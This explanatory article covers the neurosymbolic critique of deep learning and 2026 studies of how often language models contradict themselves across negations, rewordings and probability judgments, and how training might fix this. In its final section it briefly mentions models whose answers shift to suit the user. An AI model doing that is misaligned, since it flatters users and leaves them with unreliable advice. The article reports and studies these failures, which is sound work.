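# Consistency, robustness and reasoning in deep learning: the neurosymbolic critique and the evidence

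## What is deep learning accused of, and by whom?

Deep learning is the method behind most of the artificial intelligence (AI) in use today, from speech recognition to chat assistants. It trains neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple, connected numerical units, by adjusting the weights of the connections until the outputs come close to those in a set of examples. Symbolic AI, the rival tradition, stores knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and draws conclusions from them by logic or search. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic knowledge, logic or search. Its advocates argue that deep learning on its own has persistent weaknesses: its systems give contradictory answers, fail when inputs differ from their training data, reason poorly and give people no way to inspect how they reached an answer. Many deep-learning researchers accept some of these criticisms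 but reject the proposal to add symbolic methods. Versions of this dispute go back to the 1950s.

### One function, learned and written down

Much of the dispute fits into one small case, the identity function f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it receives.

A neural network has input units that represent things like pixels or digits, output units that represent the answer, and one or more layers of hidden units between them. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, and sends on a number that depends on the total. Training begins with random weights. For each example, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the gap between the network's output and the right answer, and each weight is then adjusted slightly to narrow the gap. After many rounds, the network maps inputs to outputs fairly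 well, though nobody has given it a rule for doing so.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for many years the best-known critic of deep learning, tested neural networks on the identity function in 1997. Marcus (2018) recounts in *Deep Learning* that he wrote each number in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit. He trained three-layer networks on even numbers only, then tested them on both odd and even numbers. The networks copied the even numbers from training and some new even ones, such as 6 and 14, but failed on all the odd numbers. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110).

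The arithmetic of training explains why. In the plain form of back-propagation, the change to a weight on any one example is

Δw = η · δ · a

where η is a small step size, δ is the error signal at the receiving unit and a is the activity of the sending unit. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit has a = 0 in every training example, and the weights on the connections that leave it never move from their random starting values. The last output unit, meanwhile, has 0 as its right answer every time, so training only ever pushes it down. When a 1 finally turns up in the last place, the network has learned nothing that would carry it through to the output. Marcus found that extra hidden units and extra layers made no difference.

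A symbolic system computes the same function using four parts, which Marcus (2020) describes in *The Next Decade in AI*: a variable (x), an instance (15), a binding that temporarily ties x to 15, and an operation over the variable, here "return x". A programmer writes one line, and it works for 15 and for numbers a thousand digits long, whether or not the system has processed them before. Marcus concedes that this machinery doesn't explain learning, so somebody has to know the rule first. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describe the trade-off in logical terms: a statement about every x is easy to reason with but hard for a network to learn, because in theory the network would have to see every x.

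The training examples behind the 1997 result fit "copy all four digits" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" equally well, so the network's answer was not simply wrong. People prefer the first rule, but the network's design and training favoured the second. Designers can change which rule a network learns. A network that applies the same small set of weights at every digit position has to treat the last digit like the first, so it will copy 1111 correctly. Image networks use a similar method, convolution, to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Marcus grants that convolution solves a class of problems similar to his, but denies that the solution is general.

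### What counts as neurosymbolic

Researchers use the word "neurosymbolic" loosely. In 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed six types of neurosymbolic system, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb set out. They range from ordinary deep learning whose inputs and outputs happen to be symbols, such as a network that translates text, to a network that performs true symbolic reasoning inside itself, which nobody had fully built in 2020. Between these are networks loosely coupled to a symbolic search procedure, as in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo; networks that recognise objects while a separate symbolic program answers questions about them; networks whose training data includes symbolic knowledge; and networks penalised during training for breaking logical rules.

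On the broadest reading, then, every language model (a neural network trained to predict text) is already neurosymbolic, and the dispute dissolves. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, prefer a stricter use, in which a system must join neural learning to logical reasoning in a principled way, and they note that the field still lacked an agreed formal definition. Theirs rests on two ingredients: a logic function l, which picks out the states of affairs that satisfy a formula, and a belief function b, usually a neural network's output, which weighs how likely each state is. Inference multiplies the two and adds up the results. For symbols that are simply true or false this gives

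F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

where φ is the formula and the sum runs over every way ω of assigning true or false to its symbols.

Their example is a rule for a mathematics department: a person is happy only if they have a coffee or a publication. Suppose a network processes a camera image and outputs probabilities of 0.9 for happy, 0.5 for coffee and 0.2 for a publication, and the three are independent. Only one of the eight possible combinations breaks the rule, happy with neither coffee nor publication, and its probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64. Training can adjust the network's weights to raise that probability, so the rule shapes what the network learns.

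### How the quarrel ran

Marcus, himself a party to the dispute, gives the fullest short history of it in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. AI pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy thought symbols were the only reasonable way forward, while Frank Rosenblatt argued in the 1950s for networks of neuron-like units. The two approaches were never strictly exclusive, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had recognised in 1943 that such networks can implement logic. But when neural networks revived in the 1980s as connectionism, David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland presented them as an alternative to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, that connectionist models, unlike classical ones, need not build representations from recombinable parts, and so do not explain why a mind that can think one thought can also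 think closely related ones.

After its success in image recognition in 2012, deep learning displaced symbolic methods as the dominant approach to AI. In 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, called in *Nature* for operations on large vectors (lists of numbers) to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. Hinton went further the same year and compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once wrongly supposed to carry light. Marcus's critical appraisal of 2018 responded to this rejection of symbols. LeCun called Marcus's defence of hybrid systems "mostly wrong", and a long argument on Twitter followed.

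It led to a public debate between Bengio and Marcus on 23 December 2019 at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. The organiser, Montreal.AI, billed it as "The Best Way Forward For AI". DeepLearning.AI's *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* called the exchange "remarkably civil". AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that the two agreed on systems that use deep learning alongside other methods, but disagreed over terminology and history. By Marcus's account, however, Bengio explicitly denied that the mixture needed symbol manipulation, though Marcus also noted that Bengio spoke of letting networks pass variables by name, which is a standard symbolic technique.

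### The charges

Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning in 2018, among them its need for large amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations, weak open-ended inference, opacity, and the confusion of correlation with cause. Two years later d'Avila Garcez and Lamb summarized the criticism they had heard as brittleness, lack of explainability and lack of parsimony, by which they meant an excessive need for data, computing power and energy. Apart from those about resources, the complaints concern whether people can rely on the answers, and four of them recur.

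The complaint about consistency is that a model's answers to logically related questions cannot all be true. Neither list includes this complaint, but Marcus came close to making it in a late 2018 essay for Nautilus, where he observed that most of the field did not want its models to have operations that test whether several observations and their consequences fit together.

The complaint about robustness is that accuracy falls when the input changes in ways that should not matter or that the training data did not cover. One of Marcus's examples was a system that had mastered the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The system failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height.

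The charge about reasoning is that a model does not reliably draw the conclusions that follow from what it has taken in. The charge of opacity is that people can see a network's inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them. Developers can identify a unit in a network only by its layer and position, whereas programmers can give a variable a descriptive name such as "last_character_typed". Marcus was less sure how much opacity matters in the long run, and thought it might not matter at all if systems became robust and self-contained enough.

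### Three claims that need different evidence

For each of these complaints, people on both sides tend to confuse three claims: that current systems have the weakness, that every neural network must have it, and that adding symbols fixes it. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Tests of current models show whether those models have a weakness and how severe it is, but the results go out of date. In December 2019, Marcus presented tests of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. In one test, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 continued that the number of frogs was now "seventeen". This is good evidence about GPT-2 but very weak evidence against a model of 2026.

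The claim about every neural network requires a proof or an argument from features that all networks share. No number of failures can establish it, and a single network without the weakness refutes it. In the Nautilus essay, Marcus conceded to the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich that nobody had produced formal proofs of deep learning's limits, and rested his case on what he called suggestive evidence. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that networks can represent basic logic, and Marcus himself accepts that with infinite data a deep network could represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs. The claim must therefore be that networks will not learn the general rule from a realistic amount of data. Whether they do may well depend on the design, as it does for f(x) = x.

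To find out whether adding symbols fixes deep learning's faults, researchers have to compare systems with and without the symbolic part on the same test, with similar data and computing power. They also have to count the new faults it introduces, such as a wrong rule or a search that takes too long, and consider who supplied the rule. The one-line program for f(x) = x beats the 1997 network completely, but only because its author already knew the answer that the network had to find.

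A more recent post by Marcus, *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, shows how easily the claims can be confused. He cites a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford that catalogues reasoning failures in large language models (LLMs), including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He takes the review to show how far the field has to go and, implicitly, why such models are not the right answer. The catalogue supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if one adds that the failures will survive further training or that another kind of system avoids them.

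### Who holds what

Critics who want hybrids would keep neural networks and combine them with symbolic systems. "Symbols won't cut it on their own, and deep learning won't either," Marcus wrote in Nautilus. He sees networks as naturally suited to perception and symbols to abstract reasoning. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe a cycle in which a network learns from data, researchers extract symbolic descriptions from it, a logical system reasons with those descriptions, and the results constrain the network's further learning. Supporters of hybrids disagree about how to combine the two. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, Asim Munawar of IBM rejects systems with distinct neural and symbolic parts and favours networks in which each part is both neural and symbolic. Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin cares more about guarantees. He wants a bank transfer to obey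 the rule that money leaving one account arrives in another, even if neural networks are part of the system.

Bengio represents researchers who accept much of the criticism but look for solutions within deep learning. He and his colleagues wrote in 2019 that current methods seem weak at generalising beyond the training distribution. In a later interview with AIhub, he linked this weakness to ideas from cognitive science and neuroscience that machine learning had not yet adopted. His proposals, as Marcus summarises them, include networks that divide themselves into modules and methods that infer causes from how data shift when circumstances change. Marcus is sympathetic to both but doubts they will be enough.

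LeCun also seeks a neural remedy but concedes less. He told Communications of the ACM that the familiar problems come from training a network for one labelled task, not from limits of deep learning, and that most would disappear with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from raw data without a particular task. He wants architectures that can reason, sees no need for a special mechanism for symbols, and calls explainability a "non-issue". He does not believe in scale alone, however. Marcus reads an essay by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning as accepting that more layers and more data are not enough, and counts LeCun among the sceptics about language models.

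"The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is the classic statement of the case for scale. Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had by a large margin beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In a debate with Marcus for MIT Technology Review, Danny Lange made a related point: with enough data and the right architecture, a network can learn abstractions that people cannot interpret but that work across many tasks. Hinton's November 2020 remark that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything" is often cited alongside these arguments, but he was making a claim about the method and did not say that size alone would be enough.

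Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as board games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. That was a fair objection in 2020, and it can be tested directly on later language models. LeCun and Browning, by contrast, concluded from the record so far that "it didn't pay to bet against" deep learning. Marcus calls this a weak induction, and it is weak as proof. Predictions of failure based on the failures of earlier systems are weak for the same reason.

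By October 2026 some neurosymbolic researchers had largely withdrawn from this dispute. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) wrote up discussions at a workshop of the CNRS, the French national research centre. They assume that neural models are increasingly powerful and that symbolic tools are already central to the strongest of them. They ask where else symbols can add value "alongside" such models, and suggest efficiency, constraints, certification and explanation. They hypothesise that logical knowledge would let models be smaller, need less data and generalise better, with encouraging results so far in structured settings.

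Marra and colleagues' firmest argument is that a penalty during training only makes a forbidden action less likely, while a symbolic layer that checks each proposed action can block it every time the system runs. They add that this guarantees what the user wants only if the formal specification captures the requirement and the network gives the symbols the meanings the user intended. Otherwise, a system can satisfy every rule and still do the wrong thing. They also limit the claim about explanation, since a logical trace explains how the system got from the symbols to the answer but not how the network arrived at the symbols.

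## How often do language models contradict themselves?

A model is consistent if its answers to logically related questions agree, whether or not they are true. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% in one conversation and the chance of no rain at 60% in another, it has contradicted itself. A model that answers 50% both times is consistent but useless as a forecaster. Researchers call a model's stated probabilities coherent when they obey the rules of probability. In tests from 2026, models contradicted themselves in anywhere from almost none to well over half of cases. The rate depended on the model, the kind of question and, in one experiment, whether the model got the related questions together or one at a time.

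### Marking without an answer key

Researchers can measure a model's consistency without knowing the right answers, which they would need to measure its accuracy. They need to know only how the questions are logically related. If a model says yes to a claim and yes to its denial, one of the two answers is wrong. Researchers can therefore check the consistency of forecasts about events that are years away, or of answers to questions that are too hard for people to mark.

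The relations come from elementary logic. Negating a question should turn "yes" into "no", and a second negation should turn it back. By contraposition, "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P", so replacing one with the other should not change the answer. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of any set of options when exactly one of them is true. "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone.

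A model can pass such tests and still be wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but fully coherent. But any incoherent set of probabilities can be improved. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that some coherent set always lies closer to the true frequencies.

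Most of the tests put each question in a fresh conversation, where the model has no access to its other answers. A person who had forgotten their earlier answers might well give different ones too. Andrews and Sarkar therefore treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, and leave open whether those responses express anything like beliefs. The inconsistency is still a practical problem, because two users who ask equivalent questions can get conflicting advice.

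### Five versions of one question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 families of five questions each. In one family, the base question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the conditional with "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another version puts the question in a double negation, and a third negates it once, so that the right answer becomes "no". The last puts the question in the passive voice, as a control for wording changes that have no logical content.

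The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". Gu and Chen counted a family as consistent only if the model answered all five versions correctly. The third column of the table is the second column raised to the fifth power, which is the share of families a model would get entirely right if it answered every version as accurately as the base question and its errors were independent.

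| Model | Base questions right | All five right, if errors were independent | All five right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 69.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
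| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93.2% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen stress that every model scored lower on families than on base questions. A family score can never exceed the base score, because the base question is one of the five in each family, and some further loss is expected because a model has five chances to make a mistake instead of one. The drop suggests inconsistency only if a model scores below the third column, which shows the family score expected if errors were independent. Only two of the seven configurations do, GPT-5.4-mini by 34 points and GPT-5.4 by 8, both with reasoning switched off. The other five score higher than independence would predict, because their errors cluster in the same families. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 95.1% to 86.9%, whereas a model with the same base accuracy and independent errors would have dropped to 77.8%.

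GPT-5.4-mini was often inconsistent, mainly when a question's logical form changed rather than just its wording. It answered both the base question and the passive version correctly in 98.7% of the families that had a passive version, but the equivalent figure was only 84.6% for the double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive. Telling the model to think step by step raised the family score only from 60.3% to 61.7%, while switching on its own reasoning mode raised it to 85.4%.

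GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% both with and without reasoning, because two large changes cancelled out. On nested negations, such as three denials stacked around "cats are mammals", reasoning raised its family score from 50% to 94%, plausibly because these questions require little more than keeping count, and a model that writes out its steps can remove the negations one by one. On questions about "all" and "some", the score fell from 92% to 20%. GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with it. Gu and Chen marked all 119 wrong and attribute the drop to excessive caution. Some of the caution may be defensible, because in modern logic "all A are B" does not imply "some A are B". There may be no A, and a model that reasons for longer is more likely to consider that case. Excluding the quantifier questions, reasoning raises GPT-5.4's family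 score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

Gu and Chen score families against the correct answers, so a model that gave the same wrong answer five times would count as inconsistent. This is most likely to happen with "cannot be determined", since negating a question leaves that answer unchanged. But it can't explain much of the collapse. Of the 119 answers, 114 were to the base question, the double negation, the single negation and the quantifier rewrite, which leaves 5 for the remaining version. So at most 5 of the 40 failed families can have received the same answer throughout. In the others, GPT-5.4 gave different answers to equivalent questions, although "yes" and "cannot be determined" contradict each other less directly than "yes" and "no".

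Gu and Chen ran their tests in April 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger models. o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI reasoning model, has the best score in the table, 96.9%.

### What is not the capital of Spain?

Models handle negation far worse in open questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing questions like "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer. For the questions a model had originally answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

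The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Six were open models with between 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Of these, Gemma 3-27B had the lowest rate (37%) and Llama 3.1-8B the highest (71%). The two commercial models were not clearly better, with Claude Sonnet 5 repeating its answer in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. When a model did change its answer, it nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

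These figures are hard to reconcile with CRTBench, where GPT-5.4 got both a question and its negation right in 98.6% of families. The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. CRTBench states its premises and offers three possible answers, whereas Yoon and colleagues used questions that people hardly ever ask, such as what is not the capital of Spain, and a hurried reader might take the "not" for a mistake. They checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, so answering "Madrid" again is an error, but it may be better evidence that the model missed the "not" than that it holds contradictory views about Madrid.

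### Probabilities that should add up to one

Probabilities allow a finer test, because they show how far apart two answers are. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 scenarios, such as a student about to sit an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, each from 0 to 100. Their score is

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

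so a coherent model scores zero. None did. The scores ran from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0, which means that its two estimates added up to 110 on average. When the scenario stated the rate, for instance an acceptance rate of 25%, the discrepancy disappeared in every model. The models could report a probability they had been given, and became incoherent when they had to form one.

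A positive skew means that a model's answers for success and failure add up to more than 100. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but the formula does not support that reading, because a model scores +10 whether it gives success 80 and failure 30 or the reverse. Their breakdown of GPT-5.4-mini is an example, since the model put both success and failure above 50 on average.

The size of the error also depends on how researchers obtain the model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning switched off, on 480 pairs of the form "the label is X" and "the label is not X". The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. When the researchers used the probabilities that the network assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and the model leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 pairs.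 When they had the model write its probabilities out, the average error fell to 0.122 and the lean reversed, with "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10.

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also used next-word probabilities, testing pre-trained models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. A sound model should treat "alcohol" as a likely ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and an unlikely one if "not" is removed. The models did poorly on constraints like this, and larger models satisfied some of them less often than smaller ones. Given what Li and colleagues found, these results may not hold for the written answers of a finished assistant.

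Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a closed model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The sums of its paired probabilities differed from 1 by only 0.064. But when they asked about three labels, exactly one of which applied, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Each answer was slightly too high, and the excess grew with the number of options.

Models also give different answers when a question is reworded, so a mismatch between their answers to two opposite claims might come only from the difference in wording. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, compared the two effects in three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They invented 24 situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token being either red or blue, and avoided the word "not" in the main test. The mismatch between opposite claims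 was two to ten times larger than the change caused by paraphrasing, so wording alone does not explain it, at least in models of this size.

Imel and Qi also tried a simple repair. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its opposite, they average 0.7 with 1 − 0.5 and get 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for the opposite. The two repaired probabilities always add up to 1. But in a simulation where models repeatedly responded to one another's estimates, the repaired answers ended up more accurate than the answers to the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

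### Betting against a model

Checking answers in pairs can miss contradictions that involve three or more answers. Andrews and Sarkar used a method that catches every contradiction in a set of forecasts. It relies on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit (a "Dutch book").

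In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0 (in units of its usual daily variation), 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but come to 0.7833. A gambler who treats the probabilities as prices can buy a third of a unit of each narrow bet for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a unit of the wide one for 0.2722. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and the gambler keeps 0.0111. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. To make the probabilities coherent, at least one must change by this amount or more, but none needs to change by more than this amount.

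Researchers asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, for the probabilities of 14 related events on each of 100 stock-days, using a separate conversation for each event. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

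Andrews and Sarkar then varied the conditions for GPT-OSS-120B. Remarks unrelated to the stock, including one about having had coffee that morning, made its forecasts less coherent. Remarks such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% increased incoherence the most, about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Putting all 14 questions in a single message, instead of asking them one at a time, reduced the incoherence to about the level of rounding error.

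### The law of total probability

The most recent models appear in Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested a harder rule in October. The law of total probability relates a direct estimate to one that a person builds up from cases. With two cases, z and not z, it reads

P(X) = P(z) · P(X | z) + P(not z) · P(X | not z)

where P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is true. Suppose that X is the closure of a factory and z is the claim that the newspaper reporting it is careful. A model gives 0.6 to the newspaper being careful, 0.9 to closure if it is, and 0.2 to closure if it isn't. By its own numbers, the probability of closure is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it answers 0.70 when asked directly, it has contradicted itself.

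Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. A probability of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85 and a probability of 0.62 has log-odds of 0.49, so the gap is 0.36. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

In the experiment, each model received a short set of records, such as the past reports of several news sources or the inspection log of a faulty machine. It had to infer the hidden fact, for instance which source was careful, because no record stated it. Potash put every question in a separate conversation. He also asked some of them in three wordings, to distinguish a model whose answers wobble from one whose judgments conflict however he puts the question. If r is the gap on one item under one wording, then

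r = μ + e

where μ is the item's lasting gap and e is noise from the wording. The spread among the three wordings gives the variance of the noise, σ². Averaging three wordings leaves a third of that variance, so Potash squares each item's average gap, takes the mean over all items, subtracts σ²/3 and takes the square root. A model that is merely unstable should come out near zero.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
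|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

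The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own case-by-case calculations by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, was typically about as far off as in the factory example. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean gap, but most of GLM's came from noise, which repeated questioning would average out, while much of Gemini's persisted under every wording. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and badly off on a few. Its persistent gap exceeds its mean gap because the persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors. The intervals are wide because the split between noise and persistent gap is based on only 57 items.

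All seven models were nearly coherent when the records stated every probability and the item required a simple calculation. The gaps were larger when the records used words like "usually", and especially when a claim depended on several linked facts. On items with both difficulties, the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

Potash found that longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent answers. The two best models wrote the least, and when one wording of a question elicited longer reasoning than another, the answers were no more coherent. This doesn't contradict the jump that Gu and Chen saw in GPT-5.4-mini, because they compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Potash compared longer reasoning with shorter.

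Where a model's two estimates differed by more than 0.5, its direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as where they agreed. This is partly unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A user can therefore spot doubtful answers without knowing the right ones, but can't tell which of the two estimates to trust. On these items, Gemini's direct answers tended to be worse than its case-by-case calculations, while the opposite was true for Haiku and DeepSeek.

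### People are incoherent too

People break the same rules, often more badly. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who fitted the stereotype of a feminist. People rated it more probable that she was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. People do better with a claim and its negation, usually giving them probabilities that add up to about 1. With three or more mutually exclusive options, their totals tend to exceed 1, as Jev's did.

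Zhu and Griffiths found that earlier language models erred in a strikingly human way. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

In both people and models, the sums stayed near zero when they had as many plus terms as minus terms, and drifted upwards when they had more plus terms. One theory of human judgment, the Bayesian sampler, predicts this. It holds that people imagine N cases and mix in a fixed prior expectation, of strength β, that pulls every answer towards the middle. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

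(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0 becomes 0.1 and a probability of 1 becomes 0.9. Each plus term then adds an extra 0.1 and each minus term subtracts an extra 0.1, so the sum above is 0.1 instead of zero. The pattern is weak evidence for any particular theory, since a respondent who always answered 0.5 would also produce it. The larger models in each family were more coherent, though none was perfectly coherent.

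GPT-5 no longer resembled people in this respect. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared the model with 553 Americans who, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, had each judged 78 probabilities about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win. They asked GPT-5 the same questions once for each participant, telling it to answer as a person of that participant's age, gender, education and home state. People committed the conjunction fallacy in 58.5% of the relevant judgments and GPT-5 in 18.8%. When people's probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state were added together, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.248, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5.

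The conditions favoured GPT-5 somewhat, because it had its last seven questions and answers in context and its training data may have included the election result. But people had also judged both candidates' chances in the same block of questions, and their totals were still off by a quarter. In Montana, GPT-5 rated Trump's chances 84 points above Biden's, so it did not reach its near-perfect totals by answering 50% to everything.

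The comparison weakens two possible arguments against deep learning. People can write down the rule that "A and B" is never more probable than A, yet they still break it, so contradictions alone don't show that a system lacks symbols. And GPT-5, working without outside tools, followed the rule for a claim and its negation almost perfectly, so neural networks don't inevitably contradict themselves, at least for that rule and those questions.

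## Why do models contradict themselves, and can training stop it?

Ordinary training scores each of a model's answers without comparing it with the others. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this explains several failures that researchers usually treat as unrelated, including answers that shift to suit the user and facts that a model can recall in only one direction. They propose scoring answers in groups. Versions of this idea have made models more consistent but have sometimes made their errors worse.

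### Answers scored one at a time

When developers train a model on example questions and answers, they adjust its weights, θ, to maximise

L(θ) = Σ log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the examples and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y to the question x. Training on raw text has the same form, with the next word as y and the words before it as x. Reinforcement learning replaces the log probability with a reward, but each reward still depends on a single answer.

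Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from its training data that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" is true. If so, "the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period" must be false. Suppose the model answers "true" to the first statement with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.6, and that the second never appears in the training data. L(θ) contains the term log 0.9 for the first statement and no term for the second. Cutting the 0.6 to 0.1 would remove most of the contradiction but leave L(θ) unchanged, so nothing in training pushes the model to make that change.

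Pres and colleagues would add a second term and maximise

L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

where φ is 0 if a group of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, E[φ] is its average over the answers the model might give, and λ sets how much consistency counts. In separate conversations, the model answers "true" to both statements with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so E[φ] is −0.54. Cutting the 0.6 to 0.1 raises it to −0.09, and training now rewards the change.

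Someone has to define φ correctly, which is harder than it looks. Pres and colleagues' rule for this example requires contradictory statements to receive opposite answers. It therefore penalises a model that answers "false" to both, even though both are false, since Meiji had successors and his era followed the feudal period. In response to the general objection that φ is hard to define, Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the judging.

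Their explanation shows why training does not penalize contradictions, but it does not show that models must contradict themselves. If the training data were consistent and covered every question, a model that fitted them perfectly would be consistent without an extra term in the training objective. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may emerge this way, but doubt that developers can find enough new text.

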